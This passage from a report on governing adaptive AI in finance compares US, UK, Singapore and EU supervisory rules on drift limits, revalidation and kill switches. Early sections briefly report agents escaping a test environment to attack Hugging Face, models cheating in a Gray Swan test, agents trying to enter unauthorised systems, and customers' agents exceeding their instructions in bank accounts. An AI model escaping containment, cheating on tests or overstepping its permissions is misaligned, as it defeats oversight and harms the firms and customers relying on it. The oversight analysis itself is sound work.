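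The cap can cause delays on unusual days. For example, if an airline collapses and a thousand customers dispute small payments, the agent reaches the cap and honest customers have to wait until staff raise it. Hard limits also depend on sound engineering. Faisal describes how OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

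Having staff approve all 200 small refunds, at five minutes each, would occupy about two people, so the issuer should keep approval for steps that it can't undo, such as sending money to a new account. It could also make refunds easier to undo by holding each one for a day, but every customer would then have to wait.

Pinning means requiring the vendor to keep supplying one fixed version of the model. It prevents surprise updates and keeps the validators' evidence relevant, but the firm also misses improvements. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 had a cheating rate of 14.1%, and a firm pinned to it would have kept that rate even though a version with a rate of 4.1% was available. Vendors also retire old versions, so pinning only postpones a change. The firm needs to test the replacement while the old version still works, or it may have to switch when the vendor chooses.

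A pinned model can still behave differently if the vendor changes the software that runs it, as Anthropic's 2025 fault illustrates. A firm can control both the model and the software by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and running it itself. The firm then has to pay for computers and staff to maintain them, and may have to accept a worse model. According to Faisal, the four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

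Pinning the model also does not stop other parts of the system from changing. The issuer can give one version number to the combination of model, prompt, documents, settings and tools, so that an edit to any of them creates a new version and triggers the tests. This slows down small improvements. If 2,000 test runs take three hours, even a spelling correction in the prompt has to wait three hours. A shorter test for minor edits would help, as long as someone other than the editor decides which edits are minor.

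### Incidents at financial firms

There is little public evidence of a bank's own agent acting outside its approved use. The life insurer whose agents tried to enter unauthorised systems found the problem in testing. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent AI evaluator METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception, but it is not specific to finance. Firms have reasons not to publicise such failures, so the scarcity of public cases is weak evidence that the failures are rare.

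The clearest reports from banks are about agents they did not deploy. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported that banks had detected customers' personal AI agents inside their accounts. Customers had generally given the agents access and login details, but some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026) reported that major US banks had begun detecting and removing unauthorised agents. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said his bank was blocking them, according to IBTimes UK's *Jamie Dimon Warns Against Using AI to Make Bank Payments* (2026).

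These incidents illustrate the problem of excessive permissions, though they don't show how often a bank's own agents fail. An agent that summarises a customer's spending only needs permission to read transactions. If the customer gives it their password instead, it may be able to do everything the customer can, including make payments. The bank never approved any permissions for the agent, so it has no approved list to compare them with.

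The banks were also concerned about liability for payments, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026). This could create a new kind of case for the issuer's dispute agent, in which a customer disputes a payment that their own agent made with their login. If the 200 test disputes all date from before such agents existed, good results on them don't show how the dispute agent would handle such a case. The issuer should send these cases to staff until it has a policy on them and validators have tested the dispute agent against that policy.

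## What supervisors ask for, and where their demands stop

Supervisors in the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union want firms to validate models, monitor them and respond when they deteriorate, but leave each firm to decide how much change is too much. The card issuer, for example, chose its own numerical limits on how far the fraud model could move before validators had to re-examine it. The supervisors differ more in which systems they cover and in what can happen to a firm that ignores them.

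### How far each text binds

From 2011 to 2026, large US banks followed SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk. In April 2026 the Fed, the OCC and a third banking agency replaced it with SR 26-2. The Fed expects the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and says that failing to follow it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism. Examiners can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe or unsound practices.

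If the issuer has no limit on cumulative change and its blocking rate nearly doubles, an examiner now has to argue that running the model without such a limit was unsafe. Departing from the guidance is no longer sufficient grounds for criticism. The argument that the model was unsafe is much easier to win after customers have been harmed.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but banks must still choose suitable controls for these systems through their general risk management. The OCC addressed part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC's term covers everything that a US statute defines as artificial intelligence, including an ordinary credit-scoring model, whereas AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person. The OCC considers the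 framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems. Morrison Foerster note that it creates no enforceable standards and no expectations for banks.

In the United Kingdom, the main text is SS1/23, a supervisory statement that took effect in May 2024. It sets out what the PRA expects of banks without creating new rules, but a bank that falls short can expect the PRA to ask for improvements. The October 2025 slides have less force. The PRA (2025) presented them to 21 firms in two sessions as its current thinking and asked whether firms needed further guidance.

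The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but it can count against a firm when MAS assesses how risky the firm is. Firms may phase the guidelines in, but should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*. Digital Policy Alert's summary says Sections 3 and 4 cover oversight and risk-management systems, while Sections 5 and 6 cover controls over an AI system's life cycle. In the draft, MAS listed monitoring, change management and human oversight among the life-cycle controls, so the later date applies to the parts that matter most for a model that keeps changing.

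MAS first proposed a single 12-month transition period. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade body with about 150 member firms, accepted that period if MAS supplied templates and checklists, but asked MAS to consider phasing in the more complex controls (ASIFMA (2026)). The final timetable gives firms two years for those controls.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that imposes legal duties backed by fines. A firm that breaches its duties for a high-risk system, a category that includes credit scoring, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring.

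Even then, the Act will generally not apply to a credit model already in use until its design changes significantly. Routine retraining on new data probably doesn't change a model's design. A lender could therefore launch a self-updating model shortly before the deadline and keep retraining it without the Act applying, even though every parameter might be different after a year.

### Which systems each regime covers

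Suppose the card issuer is a large bank that operates in all four places. It uses the fraud model, a model that sets consumers' credit limits, the agent that drafts decisions on disputed payments, and a fixed rule that declines any card reported stolen.

| System | US: SR 26-2 | US: OCC framework | UK: SS1/23 | Singapore guidelines | EU: high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud model, retrained nightly | Yes | Less relevant | Yes | Yes | No |
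| Credit-limit model | Yes | Less relevant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dispute agent | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Stolen-card rule | No | Only as part of an agent | Only if important | No | No |

The fraud model, the most adaptive of the four, falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. Those rules cover systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempt systems that detect financial fraud. The Act's human oversight rules therefore don't protect a customer whose payment fails at a petrol station. The exemption would probably not cover using the fraud score to cut credit limits. The high-risk rules also leave out loans to companies and trading models, although trading algorithms have their own binding EU rules.

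SS1/23 defines a model broadly enough to include systems that output text, so it probably covers the dispute agent. But it applies only to banks and similar firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which excludes many smaller lenders.

The Singapore guidelines have the widest reach, covering all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS lets firms adjust their approach to their own risks, which keeps this broad scope manageable but means two firms could apply quite different controls to similar systems. Tan reported that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

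Coverage also depends on how a firm classifies its own models. The Bank of England slides describe firms whose policies rated every machine-learning model as at least medium complexity, while their model registers listed some as low. Firms told the PRA that they monitor a model according to its tier, so a model rated too low could go unchecked for longer. The PRA also warned that a technique can look minor in one portfolio but become important when a firm uses it in many.

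Supervisors disagree about how much complexity should matter when classifying AI systems. The OCC suggests classifying them by the potential consequences of failure, the authority delegated to them and the degree of human oversight. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. MAS's draft classified them by impact, complexity and reliance. ASIFMA objected that complexity is a poor guide to harm, since a simple model can affect many clients.

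ASIFMA is right about the initial rating, but complexity still affects how easily a firm can notice that a model has changed. Staff can compare two versions of a ten-line scorecard by reading them, but they have to run two versions of a gradient-boosting model on the same cases to compare them. An adaptive model's rating should also reflect how often it changes, whatever its complexity.

### Numerical limits and frequency of checks

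On the other questions, the regimes compare as follows. The EU column describes the rules for credit scoring.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there numerical limits? | The bank sets its own | The PRA advises firms to set them | The firm sets its own | The developer sets them for testing before launch |
| How often must the firm monitor? | Depends on the model, new data and importance | Depends on the model's tier | Depends on risk | No fixed interval |
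| What is a material change? | The bank decides | One large change, or smaller ones that add up to one | The firm decides, mainly by the kind of change | An unplanned change that affects compliance or the system's purpose |
| Who must be able to step in? | The bank assigns responsibilities | The firm decides, under an accountable senior manager | The firm decides, allowing for human error | Trained staff who can override or stop the system |

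The Federal Reserve and the other agencies assume that a bank has thresholds, since they describe what to do when results fall outside them. They don't say which measures need one or how tight it should be. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no minimum interval. This makes little difference to the fraud model, which would have updated 365 times between annual reviews, but it matters more for a slow-moving model that nobody has a particular reason to check.

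The PRA recommends clear, measurable triggers for revalidation, explicitly linked to risk appetite, because firms' policies lack numerical limits and it has doubts about six-monthly checks. The issuer could base a trigger on how many honest payments its board will allow the model to block. At approval, the model blocks 10,000 payments a day, of which 8,000 are honest. If the board accepts at most 12,000 blocked honest payments a day and the proportion stays the same, the model reaches that limit when it blocks 15,000 payments a day, or 1.5% of all payments.

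The issuer might then require revalidation when the blocking rate reaches 1.2%. If the rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a night, it would reach that trigger after about three weeks, and validators would have another month before the model reached the board's limit. If the issuer monitored the model only every six months and had no trigger, it would discover the problem more than four months after the model had passed that limit.

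Banks in Singapore seem to have gone further. MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) reports that the banks it reviewed tracked their models against thresholds set in advance, usually during development and validation. Some banks used several levels, with one threshold giving early warning and others determining whether to retrain or rebuild the model.

The two findings may differ less than they seem to. MAS described thresholds for individual models, whereas the PRA looked at firms' policies. A UK bank could have a sensible threshold for its fraud model even though its policy doesn't require one. But then the threshold depends on the team that built the model, and people outside the team might not notice if a model had none.

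The AI Act comes closest to setting a numerical threshold in its rules for testing before launch. The developer of a high-risk system, called the "provider" in the Act, must test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. After launch, the provider must have a plan for monitoring the system, and the lender that uses it must monitor it too. If the lender is a bank, it meets the lender's duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. The Act therefore leaves the bank's existing supervisors to decide how closely it must monitor a credit model.

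### When retraining becomes a material change

A rule that requires revalidation after a material change works badly if staff judge each change separately. None of the fraud model's nightly updates looks material on its own, even if 90 of them together nearly double the blocking rate.

SS1/23 calls for new development tests when smaller changes to a dynamic model add up to a material one. A firm can apply this only if it keeps a fixed reference to compare the model against, such as the last validated version.

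The banks in the MAS review judged model changes mainly by type. A new architecture or training technique could require in-depth revalidation, while retraining on recent data might need only a check that the model still performed as expected. This practical approach avoids revalidating a model every night, but a check against only the previous version would miss gradual change.

Some of those banks had additional controls for "dynamic AI", their term for models that update automatically. They had to justify automatic updating and define what the software could change. For the fraud model, a bank might let the software retrain on new payments but not add an input, increase the number of trees or switch to a neural network. The banks also checked the data more thoroughly and set stricter alert thresholds.

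These controls limit how a model changes, and they are easy to enforce because software can reject a version with a new input. But retraining alone can change the model's behaviour, and the controls don't limit by how much, so the issuer would still need its limit of 0.2 points from the last validated version.

Under the AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

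Suppose a lender's model for personal loans retrains monthly. The documentation might allow new repayment data but no new inputs, require an AUC of at least 0.70, and require the model to approve between 57% and 63% of a fixed set of test applicants. If a retrained version approves 66%, it falls outside the documented limits, and the lender has to consider whether the change affects compliance with the Act and requires a new assessment.

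This is the closest any of the four regimes comes to approving a range of behaviour instead of a fixed model. Its weakness is that the Act doesn't limit how wide the range can be and providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own conformity, so a lender could allow anything from 40% to 80%. But the lender has to commit to the range before it knows how the model will behave, and an authority can later compare the model with the document.

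If a system continues to learn, the Act also requires its provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. The lender that kept declining self-employed applicants had this kind of feedback loop, and approving a small random sample of them would be one way to comply.

It is less clear whether this duty covers a model that staff refit once a year. The provider could argue that it doesn't, because such a model doesn't learn by itself while in use. But the model learns from the same incomplete data as one that does, and may keep declining the same people for just as long.

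US supervisors offer less detail, and SR 26-2 leaves the matter to each bank. Morrison Foerster reports that, for generative systems and agents, the OCC lets a bank adjust how often and how independently it checks a system, based on how quickly the system changes and how much the bank relies on models that vendors continuously update.

Vendor changes are a problem for every definition, because a firm can't assess a change it doesn't know about. MAS found that most banks had arranged for vendors to notify them of updates, but that a vendor might not report changes it considered immaterial. Some banks were therefore adding clearer terms to their contracts. ASIFMA complained that frequent, unannounced changes would make the draft guidelines hard to follow. It asked MAS to limit vendor notification to companies that supply general-purpose AI directly to a firm, leaving out the many vendors that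 add AI features to other products.

That would greatly reduce the paperwork, but it would leave out some important changes. If a vendor added a language model to the issuer's dispute-handling software, the issuer might learn of the change only from odd decisions. Notification could instead depend on what the product does, so a vendor would have to report AI that influences refunds but not AI that formats a report.

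### Who can stop the system

SR 26-2 says that banks benefit from naming the people responsible for each stage of a model's life. The Federal Reserve also describes "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get a model changed. SR 11-7 said that validation should generally be done by people who neither built nor used the model. SR 26-2 says that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, regardless of the bank's organisational structure. This gives small teams some flexibility, but also makes it easier for a bank to let developers check work they have an interest in approving.

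Examiners have begun to ask whether banks can shut a model down, though the guidance doesn't require that ability. Reuters reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that by June 2026 the OCC and the Fed were discussing AI in every routine examination (summarised in Tolomia, 2026, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*). Examiners asked whether banks had kill switches and written backup plans, who could step in when a system failed, and whether banks could leave a vendor whose system had been compromised.

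The agencies did not require particular answers and used the questions mainly to gather information. Such questions can still influence banks without creating a standard. For example, a bank that has to tell its examiner that nobody can switch off its fraud model is likely to fix this before the next visit. But banks have to guess which answers are good enough, and other firms and the public can't see what examiners accepted.

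The AI Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for signs of failure, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A lender that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties concern what people are able to do, but the Act doesn't require the lender to measure how well they do it. A loan officer might have the training, the authority and an override button but still accept nearly every wrong recommendation. Planted test cases would reveal this, and a lender could also use them to show that its oversight works, which matters more now that some regulators doubt the value of having a human in the loop.

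In its draft guidelines, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) wanted firms to account for automation bias and decision fatigue in human oversight and to document interventions, according to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026). A firm can hardly account for fatigue without deciding how many cases a person can properly review in a day.

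The draft's reference to kill switches met more resistance. ASIFMA argued that they may not be feasible in some systems and asked when a firm could use other controls instead, such as slowing a system down, sending its work to a fallback model or disabling only part of it. Practices at banks in Singapore support the PRA's view that kill switches are a last resort. The banks in the MAS review generally had contingency plans, but only a few had kill switches, which they used for mission-critical systems such as trading.

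Partial controls are often better than a complete stop, as they were when the issuer's account-age feed broke. But if a firm can't disable a system, that is a reason to limit what the system may do. Supervisors could ask how quickly the firm can prevent further harm and let it choose the method.

In the United Kingdom, SS1/23 expects each firm to make a senior manager responsible for its whole model risk framework. That manager can't monitor every model personally but can be held accountable if a model goes unmonitored.

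### Principles or fixed numbers

Most firms prefer broad principles. In late 2025, the Bank of England held three roundtables, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with the largest global banks and one with insurers. Participants supported the PRA's approach, and several called SS1/23 pragmatic. Most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

Their main evidence against adding requirements was that existing ones already slow them down. Risk-management staff approached AI cautiously, which could delay its deployment. Several participants thought validation in its current form would become unsustainable as generative and agentic systems spread, because validators try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is no longer practical for the most complex models.

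This evidence reflects firms' opinions and doesn't show how long the delays last or what they cost. The participants also disagreed about whether the caution was excessive. A three-month delay is worthwhile if it prevents a faulty credit model from reaching customers. A firm could check whether its delays are worthwhile by recording how many weeks each validation took and how many serious faults it found.

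One suggested reason for the caution is that firms wanted to be able to demonstrate comprehensively that they met supervisors' expectations. This weakens the case for relying on principles alone. When nobody has said how much monitoring is enough, a nervous risk manager may ask for more tests, and a clear limit could speed up approval. Some participants asked supervisors to share examples of good and bad practice, which would make the principles more specific without turning them into rules.

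Firms in Singapore raised more technical objections. ASIFMA warned that prescriptive rules could quickly become obsolete and that MAS's draft relied too much on assumptions from older machine learning. It also called the draft's aim of reproducible results unrealistic, especially for models that update continuously, and asked MAS to focus on whether an auditor could follow the process.

This objection is only partly convincing for the fraud model. If the issuer keeps each version of the model, its training data and its random settings, it can often recreate last Tuesday's model closely enough to investigate a complaint. It needs only the stored version to rerun Tuesday's decisions. The objection is stronger for a vendor's language model, where a stored record of each request and answer may be the best available substitute.

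ASIFMA also asked MAS to confirm that periodic revalidation might be unnecessary if independent parties could rely on the results of performance monitoring. That could work for a fixed model with quick and reliable outcomes, but it is riskier for an adaptive one because monitoring covers only the measures chosen at the start, while a validator can ask whether they are still the right ones.

The best argument for numerical limits is that without them, nobody can show that a model has breached anything. Suppose one issuer's policy is to "monitor the fraud model regularly and escalate material deterioration", while another's is to revalidate the model when its blocking rate moves more than 0.2 percentage points from the last validated version's. Both models' blocking rates rise from 1.0% to 1.9%. At the second issuer, an auditor can find the night on which the model crossed the limit and check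 whether anyone acted. At the first, the manager can reply that the change was gradual, fraud was rising and nobody considered it material, which may be true but which no record could disprove.

It doesn't follow that supervisors should choose the numbers. A limit of 0.2 points suits a model that scores a million payments a day. If a mortgage lender approves 60% of its 500 applications a month, the approval rate varies by about

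$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

by chance, so the same limit on the actual rate would be crossed in about nine months out of ten. A standard limit could also be too loose. If supervisors adopted the customary PSI cut-off of 0.25 and the issuer applied it to the shares of blocked and allowed payments, the issuer could block almost five times as many payments as at approval and still comply.

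Fixed numbers make more sense for response times than for acceptable drift. The EU can require trading firms to generate alerts within five seconds because a runaway algorithm does damage in seconds at any firm. Acceptable drift varies much more, since it depends on what the model does, how many cases it handles and how much harm a mistake does.

International firms also have reason to resist detailed rules. Participants in the Bank of England roundtables complained that differences between the UK's approach, SR 11-7 and the AI Act raised their costs and kept them from using the same system across borders. The United States has since replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that carries less force, which probably widens the gap with the EU. If every country also set its own drift limits, a bank might have to retrain, test and approve a separate version of the same model for each.

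The PRA's advice is a reasonable compromise, because the firm has to set a numerical threshold but can choose one that suits the model. But a firm can choose a threshold so loose that it never triggers an intervention, and a supervisor who only checks that the policy contains a threshold wouldn't notice.

An examiner could ask the issuer to test its triggers on artificial drift. The issuer would take data from a stable period, raise the recorded blocking rate by 0.01 points a night, and report when each trigger fired. If a trigger had not fired after a simulated year, the examiner would know it was too loose.
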